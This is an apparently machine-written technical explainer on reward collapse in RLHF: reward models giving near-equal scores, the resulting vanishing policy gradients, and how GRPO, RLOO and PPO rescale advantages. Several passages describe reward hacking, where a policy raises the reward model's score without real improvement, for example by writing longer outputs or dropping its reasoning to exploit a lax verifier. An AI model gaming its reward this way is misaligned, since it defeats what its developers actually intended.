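# Reward collapse in RLHF: when a reward model scores all outputs alike and the policy stops learning

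## What reward collapse is and where in RLHF it occurs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people prefer. It suits tasks where most people can tell which of two outputs is better but nobody can write a formula for a good one. Developers first train a reward model on people's choices between outputs. The reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the reward. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its outputs earn higher rewards. Researchers call the language model the policy here because it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt.

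The policy learns from differences between the reward model's scores for its outputs. Reward collapse occurs when the reward model gives nearly the same score to every output the policy is likely to produce for a given prompt. Training continues without crashing, but the updates carry very little information about which outputs to favour, so the policy hardly improves. This can happen even when the reward model ranks every pair of outputs correctly.

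### One prompt through the pipeline

Before RLHF proper, developers usually train the pretrained model by next-token prediction on prompts paired with good answers. This supervised finetuning (SFT) produces the starting policy. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) note in *Back to Basics*, a study of simpler algorithms for RLHF, that the SFT model often supplies the reward model's initial weights as well, and that pretraining and SFT concentrate the probability on a few tokens at each step. For a prompt such as "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue", the policy therefore produces answers from a small region of the enormous space of possible texts, and the reward model has to tell those answers apart.

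Next, an annotator (or another AI model) reads two answers to the sky prompt and picks the better one. We write $x$ for the prompt, $y^+$ for the preferred answer and $y^-$ for the rejected one. Many such pairs make up the reward model's training set.

The usual reward model is itself a language model with one small addition. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it, developers append a linear layer, the scalar head, which turns the model's last hidden state into one number $r(x,y)$. To train it they borrow the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a judge prefers one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

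$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The Bradley–Terry loss for a pair is minus the logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. At a margin of zero, the model gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. At a margin of 4, the loss is about 0.018. Lambert notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged. Since both responses in a pair share a prompt, the constant could even differ from prompt to prompt. A reward of 3.1 therefore means nothing by itself, and a histogram of rewards pooled over many prompts can look broad even when the scores within each prompt are almost identical.

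Now the reinforcement learning begins. The policy generates one or more answers to the sky prompt and the reward model scores each of them. These are on-policy outputs, meaning samples from the policy now in training; text from another model or a fixed dataset is off-policy. The algorithm subtracts from each reward a baseline $b(x)$, a reference value such as the mean reward for the prompt. What remains is the advantage:

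$$A(x,y) = r(x,y) - b(x)$$

The parameters $\theta$ of the policy $\pi_\theta$ then move in the direction $A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The update is proportional to the advantage, so a positive advantage makes the output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Almost every algorithm subtracts the baseline because this reduces the noise in the update without changing its expected value.

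The last ingredient is a brake. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, a theoretical and experimental study of what happens when rewards lie close together, write the whole RLHF objective as

$$\phi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

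The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of a frozen reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the SFT model. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ahmadian and colleagues warn that without a penalty, the policy's text loses coherence. Many implementations include the penalty in the reward by subtracting $\lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ from each output's score before computing the advantage.

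Three algorithms recur in the literature, and for present purposes they differ in where they get the baseline.

- Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains an extra network alongside the policy, the value function, which predicts the reward to expect from each point in an output. That prediction serves as the baseline.
- REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples several outputs for each prompt and needs no value function. The baseline for each output is the mean reward of the others.
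- Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, also samples a group of outputs for each prompt and uses the group's mean reward as the baseline. It then divides each difference from the mean by the group's standard deviation.

### Spread-out scores and flat scores

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the sky prompt and four to a second prompt, "Write a two-line thank-you note to a neighbour". The scores below are invented, and the baseline for each prompt is the mean of its four scores.

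| Output | Sky prompt: score | Sky prompt: advantage | Thank-you prompt: score | Thank-you prompt: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 2.00 | +2.00 | 0.52 | +0.02 |
| Second | 1.00 | +1.00 | 0.51 | +0.01 |
| Third | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.49 | −0.01 |
| Worst | −2.00 | −2.00 | 0.48 | −0.02 |

On the sky prompt, the reward pushes the policy strongly towards the best answer and away from the worst. On the thank-you prompt, it pushes in the same direction but a hundredth as strongly, and the KL penalty does not shrink to match. With $\lambda = 0.05$, an output that has become 2.7 times as likely as it was under the SFT model incurs a penalty of 0.05, which is more than the 0.04 difference in reward between the best and worst notes.

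The quantity that tells the two prompts apart is the reward variance, the variance of the reward over outputs sampled from the policy for one prompt. Razin and colleagues give it in two equivalent forms:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'}[r(x,y')]\big)^2\Big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

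The second form is half the expected squared difference between the scores of two outputs drawn independently from the policy. Expanding the square gives $2\,\mathbb{E}[r^2] - 2\,(\mathbb{E}[r])^2$, which is twice the variance, so the result is halved. If the policy produces each of the four answers with equal probability, the variance is 2.5 for the sky prompt and 0.00025 for the thank-you prompt. The reward standard deviations are about 1.58 and 0.016.

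Reward variance depends on the reward model, the policy and the prompt together, because the average is taken over the policy's own outputs. A reward model might give gibberish a score of −10, far below English prose, but if the policy never writes gibberish, that gap adds nothing to the variance and the policy learns nothing from it. Razin and colleagues distinguish reward variance from the variance of gradient estimates, which the reinforcement learning literature discusses more often. The variance of gradient estimates is sampling noise that a baseline is used to reduce, whereas the problem here is too little reward variance, which is the signal the policy learns from.

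Raw variance is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores, because multiplying every reward by $c$ multiplies the variance by $c^2$. If a reward model scored the outputs for every prompt in as narrow a range as those for the thank-you prompt, the apparent collapse would be an artefact of scale, and multiplying every reward by 100 would remove it. Razin and colleagues normalise the rewards in their experiments for this reason. The rewards for a prompt have collapsed when its outputs' scores are close together compared with the reward model's scores in general.

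Developers usually judge reward models by a different measure, accuracy, which is the share of output pairs that the reward model puts in the same order as the ground-truth reward. The ground-truth reward is what developers actually want to increase, but they can't observe it directly, so benchmarks use human or AI preference labels instead. Accuracy depends only on order. If the table lists both sets of answers in their true order of quality, the reward model ranks all six pairs correctly for both the sky prompt and the thank-you prompt. It scores 100% on each, even though it gives the thank-you notes nearly the same score.

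The Bradley–Terry loss does reflect the difference. The best and worst thank-you notes differ in score by 0.04, which implies a 51% chance that a judge prefers the better one and gives a loss of 0.673, barely below the 0.693 for a coin flip. For the best and worst answers to the sky prompt, the implied chance is 98%. Nearly equal scores on a prompt are not necessarily a fault in the reward model. If people really do split 51 to 49 over the thank-you notes, scores of 0.52 and 0.48 are correct, and the policy has little to learn from that prompt. The problem arises when people have clear preferences among the outputs and the scores don't reflect them.

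### Other uses of "collapse"

The phrase "reward collapse" already had a nearly opposite published meaning. In *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models*, Song, Cai and colleagues (2023) used it for a reward model that, late in its training on rankings, gives every prompt's outputs the same distribution of scores. They argue that "Write a short story about your best friend" should produce a continuous range of rewards, while "what is the capital of New Zealand" should produce only high or low ones. The two prompts end up with the same pattern because the ranking loss treats all prompts alike. "Prompt-independent reward distribution" is a clearer name for this problem.

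In that case, the difference between prompts disappears. The scores for any single prompt's outputs stay well apart, so a policy sampling similar outputs would still receive plenty of signal, even if the gaps didn't accurately reflect how much better one output was than another. Confusing the two meanings of reward collapse can lead to the wrong fix. Song and colleagues mention stopping the reward model's training early as a crude remedy for this kind of collapse, but early stopping tends to leave the scores for one prompt closer together, which would make the problem worse in a run where rewards are already flat.

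"Advantage collapse" is more closely related. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) study GRPO on mathematics problems, where an automatic verifier replaces the learned reward model and gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When the sampled answers to a problem are all correct or all wrong, they form a zero-variance group: each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero. Across five model sizes, He and colleagues report complete advantage collapse in 28–45% of what they call training batches, though the metric they define counts groups within a batch.

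When a verifier gives every answer in a group the same score, the arithmetic is the same as in the limit of reward collapse, but the cause can be different. The verifier may have correctly marked every answer wrong, or every answer right, because the problem was too hard or too easy for the policy. A learned reward model returns real numbers and rarely gives different outputs exactly the same score, so a monitor built to detect zero-variance groups can miss its failures entirely. He and colleagues typically count a group as collapsed when its standard deviation falls below $10^{-6}$. The thank-you prompt has a standard deviation of 0.016, more than ten thousand times that threshold, so it would not be counted.

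*RC-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training agents to use software tools, observes that nearly identical rewards in a GRPO group produce advantages that are close to zero, noisy, or both. In the table, dividing by the standard deviation turns the thank-you advantages into roughly ±1.26 and ±0.63, the same values as for the sky prompt, so GRPO updates the policy equally strongly on both prompts. This helps if the hundredths of a point between the notes reflect real differences in quality, but if they are random error in the reward model, the policy gets a full-sized update in an arbitrary direction.

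Some authors use the term "reward collapse" for symptoms in the policy. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) defines it as a reasoning model's average chain of reasoning dropping below a set length (500 tokens on one mathematics benchmark) while its accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 or more training steps. This definition does not consider the spread of scores.

Mode collapse is also a condition of the policy. Its outputs become alike, so asking the same question ten times produces ten versions of one answer. The usual explanations are a faulty reward or a badly set KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that these do not fully account for it, and that maximising expected reward over finished outputs narrows the policy by itself. On a chart, mode collapse can look like reward collapse, because any deterministic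 reward model, however good, gives identical outputs identical scores, so reward variance falls when the policy narrows. The quickest way to tell the two apart is to read a few of the outputs. If they differ in ways a person would care about but their scores do not, the reward model is probably at fault.

These conditions can also occur together. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning runs, describes a 14-billion-parameter model being trained to fix bugs in whole code repositories. The model almost never succeeded, so nearly every group of outputs received only zero rewards, and its outputs shrank from multi-line edits to about four tokens. The job kept running and the loss kept changing throughout.

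Reward hacking is a different failure, in which the policy raises the reward model's score without raising the ground-truth reward, or while lowering it. Lambert writes that optimising the learned reward typically improves the true objective early in training and later makes it worse. The reward curve climbs during hacking but hardly moves during reward collapse. Razin and colleagues trace the two failures to separate properties of the reward model. Low accuracy makes hacking more likely, because a change that the reward model scores highly may not be a real improvement. Low reward variance leaves the objective nearly flat around the current policy, so training is slow even when the reward model is perfectly accurate.

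## Why near-equal rewards stop the policy from learning

A policy's probabilities for all the outputs to a prompt add up to one, so training can make one output more likely only by making others less likely. Shifting probability this way doesn't change the average reward if every output earns the same reward, and barely changes it if the rewards are nearly equal.

### The gradient depends only on differences in reward

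Set the KL penalty aside for now. For a single prompt $x$, the average reward is

$$V(x;\theta) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

The reward model stays fixed at this stage, so only the probabilities depend on $\theta$. The chain rule gives $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, and the gradient of the average reward becomes

$$\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta) = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

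The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own outputs, so an algorithm can estimate it from a few samples without summing over every possible text, which would be impossible. For each sampled output, the algorithm computes $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the direction in parameter space that makes the output more likely, and multiplies it by the reward.

On average, those directions cancel:

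$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

If every output gets the same reward $c$, the expected gradient is $c$ times this average. The average is zero, so the expected gradient is zero whether $c$ is 0.01 or 1,000.

The same identity explains why subtracting a baseline does no harm. Taking $b(x)$ off every reward changes the expected gradient by $b(x)$ times zero. With the mean reward as the baseline,

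$$\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\big(r(x,y) - V(x;\theta)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

and only departures from the mean remain.

The cancellation holds for the average over all outputs, but a real update uses only a few samples, and their directions don't cancel. Without a baseline, a constant positive reward therefore still changes the policy by making the sampled outputs more likely. These updates average to zero over many draws, so the policy drifts randomly without improving.

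### A softmax example with three outputs

Suppose a policy can produce only three outputs, A, B and C, and has one adjustable number (a logit) for each. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $\pi_j = e^{z_j} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. Raising $z_j$ slightly changes $\log \pi_j$ at the rate $1 - \pi_j$ and the log-probability of every other output at the rate $-\pi_j$. Putting these rates into the policy gradient gives

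$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial z_j} = \pi_j\,(r_j - V)$$

The gradient for each output's logit is the output's probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the mean reward. The table shows this calculation for two invented sets of rewards, with means of 0.504 and 0.37.

| Output | Probability | Near-equal reward | Gradient | Spread-out reward | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
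| A | 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.0020 | 0.2 | −0.085 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.52 | +0.0048 | 0.9 | +0.159 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.49 | −0.0028 | 0.0 | −0.074 |

Both sets of rewards rank the outputs in the order B, A, C. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 raises B's probability from 0.300 to 0.353 with the spread-out rewards, but only to 0.3015 with the near-equal rewards. The gradient's norm is 33 times as large with the spread-out rewards (0.195 against 0.0059), which is close to the 32-fold difference in reward standard deviation (0.355 against 0.011).

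If all three outputs instead receive a reward of 5 and there is no baseline, sampling A gives a gradient estimate of +2.5, −1.5 and −1.0 for the three logits. Sampling C gives −2.5, −1.5 and +4.0. The three possible estimates average to zero when weighted by the outputs' probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but each update is hundreds of times larger than the useful gradient in the near-equal case. Subtracting a baseline of 5 removes these updates. RLOO and GRPO compute their baselines from the same group of outputs, so a constant reward always cancels. PPO uses its value function as the baseline, so if that network predicts 4.8, every output keeps an advantage of 0.2, which acts as a smaller constant reward.

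The factor $\pi_j$ matters as much as the reward difference. Suppose the policy could also write a fourth output, D, with a reward of 1.0, but does so only once in a million samples. The gradient on D's logit is then below 0.000001. Supervised finetuning on D would give its logit a gradient of $1 - \pi_j$, which is almost 1. Reward variance can therefore be low because the likely outputs have similar rewards or because the better outputs are too rare to raise it much.

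### An upper limit on the gradient

A real language model chooses tokens one after another, and all its outputs share the same parameters. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the gradient still has to be small when the reward standard deviation is small. For rewards between −1 and 1,

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \le 6\, L_{\text{out}}\, \gamma(x;\theta)\, \big(\mathrm{STD}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big)^{2/3}$$

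Here $L_{\text{out}}$ is the output length in tokens. The Jacobian term $\gamma$ is the largest change in the next-token logits per unit of small parameter change, over all positions and all beginnings of an output.

The proof uses a threshold $c$ to split the outputs by how far their rewards lie from the mean. Outputs within $c$ of the mean contribute at most $2 L_{\text{out}} \gamma c$ to the gradient, because their rewards hardly differ. Outputs beyond $c$ may have large advantages, but Chebyshev's inequality limits their total probability to $\mathrm{STD}^2/c^2$, so they contribute at most $4 L_{\text{out}} \gamma\, \mathrm{STD}^2/c^2$. Setting $c = \mathrm{STD}^{2/3}$ makes both bounds proportional to $\mathrm{STD}^{2/3}$, and they add up to $6 L_{\text{out}} \gamma\, \mathrm{STD}^{2/3}$.

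Cutting the standard deviation a thousandfold lowers this bound a hundredfold. The bound doesn't depend on the average reward, so the gradient can be tiny even when the policy's outputs are all equally bad. A tiny gradient therefore doesn't show that training has converged.

A shorter argument gives a stronger limit. *Breaking the Impasse*, a 2026 paper on training social language agents, applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the same expression. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) assumes that the gradient of an output's log-probability never exceeds some length $G_{\max}$, and obtains

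$$\|\nabla_\theta V\| \le G_{\max} \cdot \mathrm{STD}[r]$$

With the Jacobian term from the 2023 proof, $G_{\max}$ is at most $2 L_{\text{out}} \gamma$. The resulting ceiling is proportional to the standard deviation and is lower than the 2023 ceiling for all permitted rewards. The 2023 ceiling's power of 2/3 comes from splitting the outputs at a threshold. The three-output example, where the gradient and standard deviation shrank almost in proportion, is closer to the linear rule.

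Razin and colleagues extended their 2023 result to PPO. PPO generates a batch of outputs, takes several updates on it, and stops rewarding a change once an output's probability has moved by more than a fraction $\delta$ from its value when PPO generated the batch. They found that

$$\|\nabla_\theta V_{\text{PPO}}\| \le 6 L_{\text{out}} \gamma \Big(\mathrm{STD}[r]^{2/3} + \tfrac{2}{\delta}\, \mathrm{TV}\Big)$$

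where TV, the total variation distance, is half the summed absolute difference between the current probabilities and those at the start of the batch. It is zero at the first update on each batch, so PPO starts from the same small gradient. Afterwards the ceiling loosens: with $\delta = 0.2$, a TV of 0.01 adds as much to it as a reward standard deviation of about 0.03 would. The theorem also assumes that the baseline equals the true mean reward and that nobody rescales the advantages, which many implementations do.

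Training systems often update on outputs from a slightly older copy of the policy. *DGRO* (2025), which proposes a training method for reasoning models, extends the splitting argument to this case. The relevant variance is then over the older copy's outputs, so if the newer policy writes more varied text, this doesn't help training until the system samples from it.

### A lower limit on training time

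A small gradient at the start need not mean a slow run, since the gradient could grow quickly after a few steps. In their 2025 paper, Razin and colleagues ruled this out by showing that the objective's higher-order derivatives also vanish when reward variance is low. Let $t_g$ be the time until the expected reward on some prompt has risen by $g$. Then

$$t_g \ge \frac{\min\big\{1 - e^{-g/9},\; 1 - e^{-7/(3\lambda)}\big\}}{8 L^2 J^2} \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta(0)}(\cdot \mid x')}[r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x',y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

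$L$ is the maximum output length, $\lambda$ is the KL coefficient, and $J$ is the largest value the Jacobian term reaches during that time. The variance is measured under the starting policy and averaged over the training prompts. The bound applies to gains in both the ground-truth reward and the reward model's score.

If the average variance falls a thousandfold, the lower bound rises tenfold, because $1000^{1/3} = 10$. An eightfold fall doubles it.

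The bound describes a trend and can't forecast how long a run will take. For a gain of 0.1, outputs of 100 tokens, $J = 1$, $\lambda = 0.05$ and an average variance of 0.001, the minimum time is about 0.0000014. Time corresponds to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.000001 the theorem guarantees only that the gain takes at least roughly one step, and real runs can take far longer.

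In 2023, Razin and colleagues analyzed a simpler case that shows how much more low reward variance slows reinforcement learning than supervised finetuning. A linear classifier has to learn the right label for an input. The right label earns 1 and every other label earns −1, and the starting model misclassifies the input while giving all the wrong labels equal probability. Reinforcement learning needs a time of at least order $1/\mathrm{STD}^2$ to make the right label the most probable, where STD is the standard deviation of the reward, whereas supervised finetuning needs at most order $\ln(1/\mathrm{STD})$. In this setting, cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand therefore makes reinforcement learning take about a thousand times longer, but adds only a fixed amount to the time for supervised finetuning.

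The 2025 theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitesimally small steps, whereas real training has sampling noise, takes larger steps and usually uses the Adam optimiser. The Jacobian term could also grow during training and make up for low reward variance. Razin and colleagues acknowledge this, but in their experiments reward variance correlated closely with the increase in reward, which suggests that the Jacobian term doesn't compensate in practice. The bound also averages over all training prompts, so a single prompt with near-equal rewards could still improve through what the policy learns on other prompts.

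They proved a sharper result for tabular policies, which have a separate logit for every output, as in the three-output example. For any starting policy and any length of time, there is a reward model that ranks every output correctly but takes at least that long to produce a given gain in ground-truth reward, because it scores the likely outputs almost equally. A reward model that misorders nearly every pair can produce the same gain much faster if it scores one good output far above the rest and the KL coefficient is small enough. The time it needs is inversely proportional to that output's starting probability. One policy may therefore learn quickly from a reward model while another hardly learns at all, depending on how likely each policy is to produce the high-scoring output at the start.

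### What RLOO, GRPO and PPO do with close rewards

These theorems concern the plain policy gradient. Several algorithms rescale the advantages before the update, and the rescaling changes what happens to close rewards.

In a group of four outputs with rewards 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50, RLOO subtracts from each reward the mean of the other three. For the output with 0.51, that mean is 0.4967, so its advantage is about +0.013. The output with 0.49 gets about −0.013, and the two with 0.50 get zero. GRPO subtracts the group mean of 0.50, which leaves differences of ±0.01 for the highest and lowest rewards, then divides by the group's standard deviation of 0.0071. Those two outputs get advantages of about ±1.41, or ±1.22 if the code divides the sum of squared differences by three instead of four when it estimates the standard deviation.

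The hundredfold gap comes almost entirely from the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that subtracting the group mean gives the same advantages as RLOO up to a constant factor, here 4/3. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") subtracts the group mean but omits the division, so it would behave like RLOO on these four outputs.

GRPO's advantages don't depend on the size of the gaps. If the gaps shrink a hundredfold, to 0.5001 and 0.4999, the outer outputs still receive ±1.41. Exact ties still give advantages of zero, because every reward equals the mean. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a paper on exploration in GRPO, states the usual convention that the advantage is zero when the standard deviation is zero. Many implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This gives the same result for exact ties and dampens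 the advantages only when the standard deviation is about as small as the constant.

Division also treats rare good outputs differently from small gaps. For tasks where a verifier gives 0 or 1, Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, compared the two algorithms' updates. Write $\hat\rho$ for the share of correct outputs in the group, and $\widehat\nabla_+$ and $\widehat\nabla_-$ for the average log-probability gradients of the correct and wrong outputs. Ignoring clipping, the KL term and a constant factor,

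$$\hat g_{\text{RLOO}} = \hat\rho(1-\hat\rho)\,\big[\widehat\nabla_+ - \widehat\nabla_-\big], \qquad \hat g_{\text{GRPO}} = \sqrt{\hat\rho(1-\hat\rho)}\,\big[\widehat\nabla_+ - \widehat\nabla_-\big]$$

When the share of correct outputs falls from 50% to 1%, the weight in RLOO's update drops about 25-fold and the weight in GRPO's about fivefold, so dividing by the standard deviation makes up only part of the loss. *Goldilocks RL* (2026), which studies how to choose problems of suitable difficulty, derives a ceiling with the same square root as GRPO's weight. Dividing by the standard deviation also can't help a group with no correct outputs, and at a 1% success rate only about 8% of groups of eight contain one.

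Even when the division works, it makes GRPO's update a biased estimate of the gradient of the average reward, as Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out. On 0/1 tasks, GRPO in effect maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the policy's success rate on a problem. Compared with plain success rate, this function gives more weight to problems the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

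PPO implementations commonly whiten the advantages over the whole batch, subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. The table below applies the three methods to the sky and thank-you prompts from the previous section, whose scores differed from their means by up to 2 and 0.02 respectively. Each entry is the best output's advantage. The two right-hand columns show the advantages when every reward model score is divided by 100.

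| Method | Sky prompt | Thank-you prompt | Sky prompt, all scores ÷ 100 | Thank-you prompt, all scores ÷ 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, no rescaling | 2.67 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.00027 |
| Whitening over the batch | 1.79 | 0.018 | 1.79 | 0.018 |
| GRPO, division within each prompt | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |

Whitening undoes a change of scale that affects every prompt, but the thank-you prompt still counts for a hundredth as much as the sky prompt. If the rewards for every prompt in the batch were as close together as those for the thank-you prompt, whitening would enlarge all the differences and act much like GRPO.

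The baseline has to be subtracted before the rewards are whitened. Suppose every output for one prompt scores 3 and every output for another scores 1. Whitening the raw rewards gives the first prompt's outputs +1 and the second's −1. These values contain no information about which of a prompt's outputs is better, so both prompts produce random updates, just as a constant reward would.

Adam leaves the flat prompt in much the same position as whitening does. It divides each parameter's step by a running measure of that parameter's recent gradient size, which largely cancels any factor common to the whole batch. But the gradient it receives is already summed over prompts. If the sky prompt contributes 1.00 to a parameter's gradient and the thank-you prompt contributes −0.01, Adam rescales the total of 0.99 and the parameter moves in the sky prompt's direction. Razin and colleagues made this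 point in 2023. They ran their experiments with Adam, so the learning failures they observed occurred despite its normalisation.

### When rescaling restores signal and when it amplifies noise

As with the thank-you notes, GRPO's ±1.41 helps only if the gaps of 0.01 reflect real differences in quality rather than scoring error. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) separates the two possibilities by writing each reward as

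$$r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $f_i$ is the output's true worth and $\varepsilon_i$ is scoring error with variance $\tau^2$. If the error is independent of the true worth, the share of the reward variance that reflects real differences is $\mathrm{Var}(f)/(\mathrm{Var}(f)+\tau^2)$. Division by the standard deviation leaves this share unchanged while raising the total to the same level for every prompt.

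Suppose the scoring error has a standard deviation of 0.02. On a prompt where the true quality of outputs varies with a standard deviation of 1, the error is negligible. On a prompt where it varies by only 0.01, error makes up 80% of the reward variance. If rewards aren't divided by their standard deviation, this second prompt contributes a weak, mostly wrong update that other prompts easily outweigh. GRPO does divide by it, which scales the update up to full strength.

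*RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of reasoning collapse in language-model agents, derives that, all else equal, the smallest possible mean squared error of GRPO's gradient estimate for a prompt is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance. The thank-you prompt has a ten-thousandth of the sky prompt's variance, so its minimum error is 10,000 times as high. Sampling more outputs lowers this minimum only in proportion to their number.

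A reward model's errors are often systematic, so they don't tend to cancel over many updates as random errors would. If the model slightly favours longer notes for no good reason, rescaling gives the longest of four equally good notes a large positive advantage every time, and the policy learns to write longer notes. Rescaling can therefore make a stuck policy learn the wrong behaviour. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes this problem in image generation, where reward models give nearly identical scores to images in the same group. It calls the magnified differences an "illusory advantage" and identifies them as a cause of reward hacking.

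Removing the division helped in some experiments but not in others. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* tested GRPO with a Bradley–Terry-style reward on tasks without verifiable answers, the closest setting to ordinary RLHF. Removing the division made outputs more diverse and improved win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks that compare models' answers. It had little effect with sparse, noise-free rewards. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) gives the usual argument for keeping the division, which is that it makes training steadier by preventing prompts with widely spread rewards from dominating the update.

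*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) has evidence for both positions. It trains language models to recommend lists of items, and one version of its reward is the share of human responders who named an item. In a group of eight lists where only one scores above zero, GRPO gives that list an advantage of about 2.65 whether one responder in 40 named the item or all 40 did. One run with this reward, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, diverged, with its KL divergence rising from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Dividing by the standard deviation of the batch instead let the model keep improving. However, when a control on length was added, dividing by each group's own standard deviation trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model without trouble and even helped it. The paper therefore treats the fortyfold amplification as a worst case.

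A verifier's 0/1 rewards can mislead in the same way when an output reaches the correct answer by luck. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on one hard geometry problem whose verifier accepted a final answer with no reasoning. If one output in a group of eight is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. Over 58 steps, the model's average response shrank from 510.7 tokens to 45.7 and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%, far more damage than a group with eight wrong answers would have done.

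### A small scale and a lack of separation

Two different faults produce small numbers in the reward log, and only one of them responds to rescaling.

A reward model has a small scale if it compresses all its scores by the same factor. Suppose it gives ±0.02 and ±0.01 to the answers for the sky prompt, as in the table's third column, and its scores for every other prompt are also a hundred times too close together. Multiplying all rewards by 100 restores the original advantages exactly. Whitening corrects the scale automatically. Adam also corrects for much of the compression, but it can't restore the balance between the reward and the KL penalty because it rescales both together.

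Multiplying the rewards can't recover a preference that the reward model hasn't represented. If the model's scores span four points for the sky answers but only 0.04 for equally different thank-you notes, multiplying by 100 gives ranges of 400 and 4. The ratio between the prompts stays the same, and so does the ratio of true differences to scoring error within each prompt. Dividing each prompt's rewards by their own spread equalises the ranges, but doesn't change the ratio of true differences to error.

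A check on a real run should therefore compare the within-prompt standard deviation with both the size of the reward model's errors and the overall spread of its scores.

### What still moves the policy when rewards tie

The full objective also contains the KL penalty, and tied rewards do nothing to cancel it. For the three-output policy, the penalty adds the following gradient to logit $j$:

$$-\lambda\, \pi_j \Big(\log\frac{\pi_j}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref},j}} - \mathrm{KL}\Big)$$

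At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every logarithm is zero and the penalty has no effect. Once training on other prompts has changed the shared parameters, the penalty moves the policy back toward the reference model.

Suppose the reference model gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and training has moved the policy to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the penalty's gradients for A, B and C are about +0.0053, −0.0056 and +0.0003. The near-equal rewards gave B a gradient of +0.0048, so B's total gradient is slightly negative and training makes the best output less likely. With the spread-out rewards, B's gradient of +0.159 is almost 30 times as large as the penalty's gradient for B.

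This limits the final result as well as the speed. The policy that maximises the full objective has probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$. At that optimum, B's probability is above 0.9999 with the spread-out rewards but only 0.28 with the near-equal rewards, however long training lasts. If the near-equal rewards are just small in scale, multiplying them by 100, or equivalently dividing $\lambda$ by 100, removes the limit.

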